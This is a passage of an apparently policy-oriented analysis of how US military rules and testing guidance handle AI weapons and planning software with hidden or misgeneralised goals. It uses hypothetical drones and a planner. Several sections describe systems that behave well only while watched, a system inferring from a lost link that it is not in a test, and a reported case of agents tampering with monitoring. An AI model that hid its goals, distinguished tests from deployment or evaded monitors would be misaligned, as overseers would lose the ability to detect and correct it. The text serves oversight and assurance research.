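The directive's guidelines are meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If the drone attacks an allied radar, that is an unintended engagement whatever the reason. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), counted only force that caused damage. Under the newer wording, a missile that narrowly misses the radar appears to count too.

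Both versions define a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended or designed. They list possible causes, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration and unanticipated battlefield situations. Neither version names wrong goals or flawed training as causes, but both state that the list is not exhaustive, so they are not excluded.

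This supports a broad reading, in which the directive covers misalignment because it defines the harm by its outcome. On that reading, the programme must reduce the risk that a hidden goal sends a missile at an ally, just as it must reduce the risk from a faulty fuse.

On a narrower reading, the directive covers only what realistic tests reveal. Its main requirements before a weapon enters service concern design, testing and training, and an office that met them and saw no failures would have done its duty. A weak argument for this reading is that the drone has no "inability", since it can distinguish allied radars from hostile ones but does not use the difference. An officer whose radar the drone had just destroyed would reasonably say that it did not perform as intended.

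The broad reading is more convincing about what counts as a failure. The testing rules determine whether anyone must also look for the cause before a failure occurs.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 version of the directive said that testing, training and procedures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 version says that these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" of this, although its testing section still gives "to ensure" as the aim. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters the changes as a whole were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

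The new wording is more accurate statistically, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work. But it also makes a failure to detect a hidden goal easier to excuse. If "ensure" is taken literally, the drone's first attack on an ally proves that the tests did not achieve what the directive required. Under "sufficient confidence", the programme office could argue that its 300 clean trials gave it good grounds for confidence at the time.

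The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, but it instructs senior reviewers to match the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. They could therefore require stricter testing for a weapon that might destroy an allied air defence battery.

The content of the trials matters more than their number. The 2023 version of the directive calls for testing against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which encourages testers to stage jamming and decoys. Before development begins, reviewers must also verify that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. A conscientious tester could cite either that requirement or the general demand for realism as a reason to switch on an allied radar during a trial. The directive permits such a trial, which would expose the drone's misalignment, but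 a tester who never thought of it would break no explicit rule.

The directive's best basis for a search is its requirement that testing include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 version limited this to behaviour caused by complex operational environments. The 2023 version dropped that limit, so the requirement can now cover behaviour caused by training. It still concerns only behaviour, and the directive doesn't say what the analysis should involve. An office could comply by studying any odd behaviour seen in its trials, without trying to provoke new behaviour.

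However, the 2023 version also narrowed some warnings about loss of control. Several passages in the 2012 version warned of failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system". This probably meant losing control to an enemy, which other passages spelled out, but a reader could have applied it to a system that resisted its own operators. The corresponding passages in 2023 mostly refer to interference by unauthorised parties, which would not cover a system acting on a goal it learned in training.

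The rules for testing later changes to a weapon also fit conventional software better than neural networks. They refer to operating states and to a matrix showing how the system can move between them. Suppose the drone's states are searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Testers could check every possible transition, such as whether the drone can go from searching to attacking without tracking first. But a drone that attacks only enemy radars and one that attacks any transmitting radar would have the same states and transitions. A complete check of the matrix would not distinguish them, because they differ in which tracked radars they decide to attack.

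### Stopping a weapon that seems to be working

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time, a geographic area and other limits that match its commanders' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version set only the time limit. (It also had a clause on lost communications for some semi-autonomous weapons.)

If the drone attacked an allied radar inside its permitted area and on time, the attack would not trigger the duty to stop or ask, and the mission would be going well by the drone's own measure.

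The geographic limit could still prevent many of these attacks, even if nobody knew about the goal. In the earlier example, the drone attacks an allied radar in 10% of wartime missions. Suppose planners can draw the permitted area so that it excludes the allied radar in nine out of ten of those missions, and separate software keeps the drone from attacking anything outside the area. The chance of failure per mission is then

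10% × 1/10 = 1%.

That is a large improvement, though still 200 times the failure rate on the test range. The limit is a barrier like those in nuclear weapons, but it works less well when allied and enemy forces are close together, which is also when the drone is most dangerous to allies.

The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". People can use that ability only after the system has misbehaved and somebody has noticed. In the raid by 20 drones, about ten might attack the allied radar within minutes of each other. An order to ground the fleet could protect allies from the next raid but would come too late to protect them from the first.

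The supply planner could store passwords for months while producing excellent plans, so its users would see no reason to deactivate it. Someone would have to check its logs to find out, and a more capable system might tamper with the monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did in October 2026.

The same principle also calls for systems to have the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". This is more helpful, because people can avoid a consequence only if they anticipate it. An official who wanted to fund a search for such consequences could cite this wording, but it includes no test for whether a system has the ability.

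Before a weapon enters service, reviewers must also verify that testers have shown it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. This is a sensible precaution against problems that tests miss. But a quick correction to a neural network may be too narrow. If engineers retrained the drone on recordings of the radar it had attacked, it might learn to spare that model of radar and keep attacking others. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* was too narrow in the same way.

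### Three officials who can refuse

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the Pentagon's research chief for the first review and its acquisition chief for the second.

Like Peurifoy at Sandia, these officials don't work for the programme office and can stop a weapon by refusing to approve it. They are also responsible for more than a single programme, so they have more reason to care about losses that would fall on combat units. If they suspected a hidden goal, they could demand a search for it. But Peurifoy was checking whether a weapon had particular safety devices, and the directive gives its reviewers no equivalent check for learned goals.

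Before fielding, they must verify that a monitoring system is in place to identify and address changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This is the most promising item on their list, and it comes close to a rule about distribution shift. Software could compare the signals the drone receives in war with those in its training data and report that friendly radar signals, almost absent from training, now appear in a fifth of missions. It could do this even if nobody knew the drone had the wrong goal. If the report arrived early in a campaign, it could prompt the ten trials that would expose the goal.

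This kind of monitoring would be less useful for the planner, whose inputs might look the same in service as in testing even though the passwords were now real and reviewers no longer read its logs. The requirement mentions changes in use, which could include a decision to give a system more access, but someone would have to recognise that decision as a possible cause of failure.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Retraining on new data could give a drone a different goal without changing its task or the structure of its network, and officials would then have to decide whether its algorithm had changed substantially. Changes made after initial operational testing must go through appropriate further tests even if they don't require a new senior review.

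Some weapons don't need senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing requirements.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a programme could not use it to skip tests. The 2012 version of the clause did not allow legal reviews to be waived. The 2023 version omits that exception, but another part of the directive still requires legal reviews.

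Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are. DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Reviewers may therefore have asked about learned goals without the public knowing.

Congress now requires the Pentagon to report more about autonomous weapons, as *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under a newer law, it must also notify them in writing within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress would therefore learn if a weapon had skipped its review, but not necessarily whether completed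 reviews had considered anything beyond test results.

### Systems outside the directive

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or any system that is not a weapon, so it excludes the supply planner and an AI agent that breaks into enemy networks. Such systems are the most likely to use a language model that could work out when nobody is supervising it. The directive does cover the radar-hunting drone, which has no concept of supervision. It therefore applies mainly to systems that might misgeneralise a goal and leaves out many that might scheme.

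There is a reasonable case for this limit, because the directive is about the use of force and supply-planning software can't fire a weapon. Other policies also govern software, and a rule covering every computer program in the Pentagon would be unworkable.

But software can strongly influence whom people attack. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran in 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If a model ranks possible targets and a person approves each one, the weapon that carries out the attack need not be autonomous. A wrong goal in the model could then affect thousands of decisions without a senior review of the model under this directive.

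CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updated definitions, arguing that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Either change might bring language models before the senior reviewers, who would then face a harder version of the drone problem, because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well in the tests they rely on.

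Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook issued in November 2024, covers more kinds of system because it applies to AI throughout defence, including software that is not a weapon. It builds on principles from 2022 that call for continued checks on reliability as systems learn or move into new contexts. Those checks address distribution shift, but a system with a hidden goal could pass them if they measured only performance. Chinese officials have put more emphasis on whether people can stop a weapon. A 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI called for weapons to remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. In papers for United Nations talks, China has also listed the traits of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, one of which is learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed human expectations. That trait involves learning after deployment,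 whereas the drone acquired its goal in training. China does not appear to have published testing rules as detailed as Directive 3000.09, and its diplomatic statements are weak evidence of what its armed forces check.

### Steerability and the other definitions in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that reaches many of the systems the directive leaves out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines each of these properties, and they would apply differently to the drone and the planner:

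| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Drone that attacks any transmitting radar | Planner that stores passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Looks reliable if the conditions include no allied radar | Looks reliable because its plans are good |
| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Not robust, but only a trial with an allied radar would show it | Looks robust if testers measure only its plans |
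| Steerability | People's ability to shape internal behaviour towards given objectives | In doubt, because training instilled the wrong objective | In doubt for the same reason |
| Controllability | People's ability to monitor operation and outcomes and correct problems | Helps after the first attack, or earlier if monitoring is good | Helps if somebody monitors its use of passwords |

The reliability requirement is least effective against hidden goals, because the "given conditions" can be just the test conditions. Robustness is better suited to goal misgeneralisation, since it explicitly extends beyond intended operating conditions. But it offers little protection when the options available to the system change, because the planner can use new access without planning any worse.

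Steerability is the most useful of the four definitions because it is the only one that mentions objectives, and it refers to a system's internal behaviour as well as its results. Read strictly, it would require evidence that the system had learned the objective its developers gave it, and not another that produced the same test scores, which is in effect a requirement to search for latent misalignment. For the drone, that evidence could come from trials that separate "hostile" from "transmitting", or from examining the network itself.

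A looser reading is also possible and would be much easier to satisfy. The drone's developers shaped its internal behaviour by training it, and they believed they had trained it to attack enemy radars, so they could say they had designed it to be steerable. The memorandum gives no method for checking such a claim.

Officials may also have been concerned with a different problem, namely who controls the model. The same paragraph requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. In that context, "steerable" might just mean that a model follows the government's instructions instead of its supplier's. A model could follow the government's instructions in every test and still have a hidden goal.

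The memorandum's definition of AI incident response has a similar limitation. It covers performance degradation, data loss and data spillage, whether intentional or not. The drone's attack on an ally would presumably count as degraded performance. A system that kept performing well while pursuing a wrong goal might not count as an incident unless it also leaked data.

Even so, the memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, as far as their missions require. An agency that wanted to study accidental goals in AI could describe the work as research on steerability, without having to identify an adversary. This is a better opportunity for such research than the defence programmes on adversarial attacks offered, although the memorandum provides no funding.

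### Advice for testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, issued in September 2025, is the most detailed public advice on testing autonomous weapons. It says that AI components whose workings testers cannot see lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios", and that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. For example, an instruction to "attack enemy radars" could be incomplete if nobody had specified what a drone should do when friendly radars were also transmitting.

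For unexpected behaviour, the guidebook recommends a range of methods, several of which could expose the drone's goal. One is automatic domain randomisation, which in general means varying the conditions of a simulation at random. The CoinRun researchers did something similar by moving the coin. Suppose a simulator switches on a nearby allied radar in half its runs. The drone would attack the allied radar in a quarter of all runs, and the chance that it got through 20 runs without doing so would be

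(¾)²⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

The testers would have to include friendly transmitters among the things the simulator could vary, but they would not have to suspect this particular goal. Thinking to include the transmitters is easier than guessing the goal, but it still requires some imagination. Automated searches for outliers, another of the guidebook's methods, have the same limitation because they can cover only the conditions that the simulator can represent.

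Cognitive instrumentation, which records how a system perceives its situation and reaches decisions, could help testers interpret what they found. If the records showed that the drone had correctly identified a radar as friendly and attacked it anyway, testers would know that the problem was its goal and not its perception. But a neural network may not represent "friendly" in a form testers can recognise, which would make the records less informative.

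Another recommended method, runtime assurance, typically uses a simpler program to check a system's actions while it operates and to block unsafe ones. The drone might have a separate list of allied radar signals that it could never attack. This would protect the allied battery even if nobody had discovered the drone's goal. A log of blocked attacks would then reveal the goal, and could do so before the deployed drone had killed anyone.

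The guidebook also suggests assurance cases, in which developers set out a claim about a system and the evidence for it. A claim such as "the drone attacks only hostile radars" would at least give a reviewer reason to ask what evidence shows that the drone doesn't simply attack whatever is transmitting. Developers who had run 300 trials in which only the enemy transmitted would have no such evidence.

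If testers used all these methods thoroughly, they would have a good chance of finding goals like the drone's. But the guidebook states that it is not a directive, so a programme office under pressure can leave out the methods it finds slow or expensive. The guidebook also excludes business systems and decision aids that do not act physically, so it does not cover the planner or the software that ranks targets, which the directive does not cover either.

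### The overdue directive and the defence bill

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by about 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and there seem to be no news reports of one. It may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without announcing it. For now, the 2023 directive is the latest version that outsiders can examine.

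Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried about the effect of such a short deadline. On 12 June he sent six questions to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, and asked for answers by 26 June (Gallego, 2026). He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting recommendations. The question covers friendly fire whatever its cause, including misalignment, and extends to software that the directive leaves out.

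The letter gives armed forces another selfish reason to care. Gallego warned that allies might restrict American bases or flights after an incident, and that an adversary might therefore try to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. These risks raise L, the loss that a search could avoid in the earlier model. But Gallego's questions about causes concern foreign manipulation, not a system that has learned the wrong goal without an enemy's help. NOTUS reported in June that Gallego had not yet received a reply.

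Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update to the directive because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That incentive is a fair reason to expect the Pentagon to keep demanding tests even if the rules become looser. It is less reassuring about hidden goals, because the current rules don't clearly require anyone to look for them and an interest in reliability may not lead the military to do so.

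A Pentagon official also told NOTUS that a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it allows an approved weapon to choose and attack targets by itself, so it does not require a human in the loop in the ordinary sense of the phrase. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding to launch the radar-hunting drone and then have no part in choosing which radar it attacks.

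Congress may turn some of these policies into law through the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. This version would also write the directive's review process into law, so a future secretary could not simply drop it.

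The committee's language largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their text (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) specifies that human operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate a system. It still ties deactivation to systems that "demonstrate unintended or illegal behavior", so it has the same weakness as the 2020 principle when a system's goal stays hidden.

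The most useful new clause for finding hidden goals would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose three units each see a drone turn towards an allied radar and stop it before it attacks. Each unit might dismiss this as a glitch, but an analyst who saw all three reports could notice that an allied radar had been transmitting every time. However, collecting the evidence does not guarantee that the problem will be fixed, as the Patriot's identification fault showed.

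The committee's version would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons function as anticipated. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress approved both, the office would have to meet a stronger duty to test autonomous weapons with far less money.

As of late 2026, Congress could still change or drop the repository and the other Senate clauses before the bill becomes law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version separately calls for updates to policy on autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. On 22 October, the Center for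 American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). POGO (2026), which monitors government spending, has called the bill "almost done", but Congress does not appear to have released a final text.

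## Weapons that operate without communications

Many protections in military rules depend on a working radio link. Operators can deactivate a misbehaving drone only if the order reaches it, and analysts can compare its inputs with its training data only if it sends those inputs back. In war the enemy tries to break the link, so armed forces want weapons that can operate without it.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

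A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which makes it harder for the drone's receiver to pick out the operator's signal. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. The ratio of noise to signal at the drone is therefore

noise ÷ signal = (Pⱼ ÷ Pₒ) × (dₒ ÷ dⱼ)²,

where Pⱼ and Pₒ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₒ are their distances from the drone. Suppose both transmitters are equally powerful, and the jammer stands beside a target 20 kilometres from the operator. Halfway there, the ratio is 1. When the drone is one kilometre from the target, the ratio is 361. The link is most likely to fail near the target, where the operator needs it most.

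One remedy is terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone during the last part of its flight. According to Tan, early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing an operator-selected target after losing the link. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path without a signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets.

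Autonomy is appealing because it can let drones hit targets after jamming cuts their link to the operator. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of every 100 drones, and a drone without a link always misses. Only 40 can hit a target. If onboard software lets 50 of the other 60 hit one, the total rises to 90. Both sides in Ukraine also avoid jamming by steering drones through long fibre-optic cables, but a cable limits how far a drone can fly.

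The United States is reorganising its forces to field many more drones. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star commander. He argued that Ukraine showed the need for a system that maximises the ability to adapt (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

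A memo of 30 November set the next deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The team preparing the command had until 4 December to send guidance to the forces. It has until 31 December to discuss the command's powers with Congress and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander. The target for initial operations is 1 October 2027. The memo's mission statement covers speed, scale, cost and adaptation but not testing. The memo is only one page long, so it is weak evidence of what the command will do.

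### What a lost link changes

Suppose a drone loses contact with its operator a few minutes before it reaches the area it has to search. The operator can no longer call off an attack, even after learning that friendly troops have moved in. Nobody receives the drone's video, so nobody can tell which of several vehicles it has selected. If it explodes on impact, its log of sensor data and target rankings will probably be destroyed too. Its unit may record it as lost to jamming whether it hit a tank, an ambulance or an empty field.

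The drone's inputs also change, because an enemy who jams the control link will often jam satellite navigation too. The drone must then estimate its position from its own motion or by matching camera images to a map. If motion estimates drift by 2% of the distance flown, the estimated position will be off by 800 metres after 40 kilometres. The switch to these estimates is a distribution shift for any network that uses position as an input.

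Navigation errors also weaken the boundary that kept the radar-hunting drone away from allied batteries. In the earlier example, the boundary cut wartime failures from 10% of missions to 1%. If navigation errors made the boundary ineffective in one in five of the missions where it would have prevented a failure, the failure rate would rise to 2.8%.

Losing the link also lets the drone attack more targets. While the link works and the operator makes no mistakes, the drone can attack only those targets within reach that the operator would not veto. Once the link fails, it can attack any target within reach. A goal that favours targets the operator would veto may have had no visible effect until then.

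For software at a headquarters, losing the link can remove options as well as supervision. While its connection is down, the supply planner with the goal of keeping its network access cannot log in to another base or do much of what it could otherwise have done unsupervised.

Unlike a simple target-selector, a capable system might treat a lost link as evidence that it is on a real mission and not in a test. Test ranges normally keep some way of stopping a weapon that strays, so complete loss of contact should be rare there. Suppose the system loses contact in 1% of test flights and 60% of wartime missions, and initially considers a test and a mission equally likely. After losing contact, it should put the odds of being on a real mission at 60 to 1.

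### A fault that operators keep correcting

A simple system can become more dangerous without a communications link even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a drone carries a trained selector that picks a vehicle and shows it to the operator, who approves or rejects the choice. After a rejection, the selector picks another vehicle. The developers wanted it to find enemy armoured vehicles, but it has learned to pick large, hot vehicles, which include some buses and ambulances.

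The figures in this example are invented. The selector's first choice is wrong in 8% of missions. The operator rejects 95% of the wrong choices and none of the right ones, and the second choice is always right. The chance of attacking the wrong vehicle is then

- with the link: 8% × 5% = 0.4%
- without the link: 8%

The rate is 20 times higher without the link, although the selector makes the same choices. Supervised trials measured how well the drone and its operator performed together, and the operator was responsible for much of the lower rate.

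In 300 supervised trials, the drone would have about a 30% chance of never attacking the wrong vehicle. But the logs would contain about 23 rejected choices, so anyone who counted them would see the fault. That makes this goal much easier to find than the radar-hunting drone's. A programme office might still not count the rejections, because the strikes would look accurate.

Training can leave the fault in place for the same reason. If developers reward the selector for what the drone finally hits, a perfect selector succeeds in 100% of supervised missions and this one in 99.6%, so training does little to correct the goal. Rewarding the selector's first choice instead would widen the gap to 8 percentage points. Developers could also penalise each rejection, but the selector would then learn to avoid what operators reject, and an operator watching blurred video might approve a bus.

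A system that behaves well because it knows that someone is watching is a different problem. Suppose a more capable system has the same wrong goal but has worked out that operators would reject its preferred targets and report the fault. It proposes only proper targets while the link works, so its logs contain no suspicious rejections. When the link fails, its choices change. Testers could tell the two systems apart by comparing their first choices:

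| System | Wrong first choices with the link | Wrong first choices without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selector that picks hot vehicles | 8% | 8% |
| System that behaves because it is watched | 0% | 8% |

An increase after the link fails would not prove that a system had detected the lack of supervision, because jammed navigation could also make an ordinary selector perform worse. Testers could check by cutting the control link while leaving satellite navigation on.

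### Evidence from fielded weapons

Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself, without a communications link. Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its task is much like that of the radar-hunting drone, although the first Harpy long predates today's neural networks. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, which can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets where jamming prevents radio control.

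No public case appears to show either of the two problems in a fielded weapon. This is weak reassurance about a target selector whose operators had been correcting it, because a drone that explodes out of contact leaves little evidence of why it chose its target. Experts may also disagree about whether the drone chose the target at all. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone hunting convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this.

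It is less likely that these weapons behave differently because they recognise that nobody is watching. The onboard AI in Tan's examples navigates and finds targets, and nothing suggests that it can reason about supervision. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments, such as the one in which a backdoored agent checked for a supervisor before stealing keys, but researchers had planted that behaviour.

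Language models could reason about supervision, but no fielded weapon appears to use one on board to choose targets. Companies mostly promote language models for planning and command. For example, Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions and suggest courses of action to commanders.

The EdgeRunner military model has 20 billion parameters, which would take up about 10 gigabytes at four bits each. A good laptop can hold that much in memory, so a brigade headquarters could keep a planning model running after losing its connection. On a small drone, memory would be less of an obstacle than powering and cooling the computer and making the model respond quickly enough to be useful in flight.

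### What the rules require when the link fails

In 2012, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed not to select and attack new targets by themselves when communications deteriorated or failed. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The requirement did not cover autonomous weapons.

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 dropped this clause, but the practical change may be small. Under the current wording, a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode, so it would usually need senior approval. The 2012 version also required senior approval for weapons that fell outside the clause, so neither version banned them outright.

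Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic thought that nobody had used the senior review process by the time the 2023 directive came out. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

The 2023 version lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. It also still requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its limits to stop or get further operator input. Without a link, the weapon cannot get that input, so it has to stop. This rule would not stop a drone that was attacking an ambulance within those limits.

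The revision also made some human supervision more dependent on communications. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, compares the two versions in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The original waived senior review for supervised weapons defending a base only if people were on site and could shut them down by hand. The new one also waives it when operators supervise the weapons from elsewhere on a network. If an enemy jams that network, operators may lose the ability to intervene, which is what makes the weapons "supervised".

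In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, a bill that would restore and widen the lost-link clause. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would cover autonomous as well as semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. When communications deteriorate or fail, such a weapon could not select and attack individual targets, specific groups, or general classes or types of target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

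The wording is ambiguous for the radar-hunting drone. On one reading, if the operator has selected "enemy radars" as a type, the drone may choose among them without a communications link. On a stricter reading, the operator must also have selected the particular radar. The stricter reading seems better, because the clause lists individual targets separately from types. It would also rule out much of the autonomy that jamming gives militaries a reason to build, including the independent search that the V2U can reportedly carry out.

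Other parts of the bill would be hard to satisfy without a communications link. Weapons would have to report their status to operators in real time or near real time, and keep records of target selection detailed enough for later review. A commander would have to review any action likely to result in an unintended engagement before the weapon took it. This review would help only if the weapon recognised such actions, and nothing in the hot-vehicle selector would cause it to flag a bus.

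### Limits that work without a signal

Designers can limit what a disconnected weapon does without knowing its goal. The usual limits contain different faults:

| Limit | What it contains | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long searches and errors that grow during the flight | A wrong attack before time runs out |
| Area | Attacks outside the boundary | Wrong targets inside it, and navigation errors |
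| Preset targets | Attacks on anything the operator did not select | Mistaking another object for the selected one |
| Return to base | Further attacks after contact is lost | Attacks before it turns back, and getting lost on the way |
| Self-destruction | Further attacks, even if navigation has failed | Harm where the drone comes down, and loss of its records |

A time limit is the most reliable under jamming because a clock needs no outside signal. An area limit is less reliable because the enemy can jam the navigation it depends on.

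Preset targets offer the tightest control in principle, but the targets can move after launch. Tan describes a swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a particular formation of tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to search for them one by one. If the selector itself decides which vehicles belonged to the formation, a wrong goal can also affect that decision. A separate program that compared each target with stored images could provide some protection if it didn't have the same weakness.

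People have the best chance of recovering a drone's records if it returns to base when it loses its link. But if every drone does this, the enemy can stop a whole raid by switching on a jammer. Self-destruction has the same drawback. The safest responses to a lost link defeat the purpose of building a drone that resists jamming, so armed forces have a strong reason to choose looser limits.

### Testing with the link cut

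Testers could reproduce many of these conditions on a range. They could fit a dummy warhead, set out enemy vehicles among buses, ambulances and friendly vehicles, cut the control link at unpredictable times, and jam satellite navigation on some flights. Flying the same layouts with the link working would give them a baseline.

An independent recorder, with its own camera, battery and storage, would show where the drone went and what it aimed at. The drone's software should have no access to the recorder, so it cannot alter the log or use the recorder to detect a test. If the hot-vehicle selector chose wrongly in 8% of flights, 36 flights without a link would give testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong choice.

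These trials would still not reveal the radar-hunting drone's goal if no allied radar was transmitting. A short trial is also weak evidence of how a system would behave if it spent days out of contact.

Testers need an emergency receiver on the drone that lets them bring it down if it heads for a town. A capable system that detected this receiver could infer that it was still on a test range. Removing the receiver would make the trial more realistic but more dangerous.

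Armed forces can make a lost link less informative to the system by routinely cutting links in tests and exercises. In the earlier calculation, if contact failed in 60% of test flights as well as 60% of missions, losing contact would leave the odds of a mission versus a test at 1 to 1. The system might still find other clues that distinguish the two.

### How disconnection affects the demand for assurance

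The incentive argument seems stronger for weapons that operate without a communications link. An attentive operator who can stop wrong attacks is a cheap substitute for a selector with the right goal, but jamming cuts the operator off. In the hot-vehicle example, this makes wrong attacks 20 times as common. The increase raises L, the loss that a search for the fault could avoid, and gives commanders a reason to ask how the selector performs alone.

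Some evidence suggests that buyers hold back autonomy they could use. Tan reports that the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still decided whether it should attack each target. Tan also finds no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon. Some of this restraint may be due to law and policy rather than doubts about reliability.

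But a commander facing heavy jamming may compare the disconnected drone with one that crashes, rather than with a well-supervised one. In the earlier example, onboard software added 50 hits for every 100 drones. If 8% of those were on the wrong target, the commander would gain 46 correct hits and four wrong ones. A commander who was losing might accept that trade, especially if the wrong targets were unlikely to be friendly troops.

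Searching for hidden goals is more affordable when a large fleet shares the same software. A $10 million search costs only $100 a drone if it covers 100,000 drones. Frequent updates could undo this saving, because retraining can change what a selector has learned. If developers released a new version every week and each needed a full search, the searches would cost $520 million a year. Developers could probably reuse much of the earlier work, but the fast adaptation that Hegseth wants would still make assurance more expensive.

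Disconnection also keeps officials from seeing the failures that might persuade them to pay. Armed forces could record some of these failures by fitting a few drones with recorders that eject before impact and send a short report once they are clear of the jamming. If 5% of drones on 10,000 missions carried a recorder and half the reports got through, analysts would have 250 reports, about 20 of which would show the hot-vehicle selector choosing the wrong target.

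## How the Pentagon buys and tests frontier language models

The Pentagon buys its most capable language models from companies that have already trained them, so it can't choose the training data as a drone's manufacturer can. It can still decide which tests to run, what to demand in contracts and which risks to accept. Its purchases since 2025 are therefore the most direct evidence of whether a military buyer asks about hidden goals.

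### Contracts and tests before use

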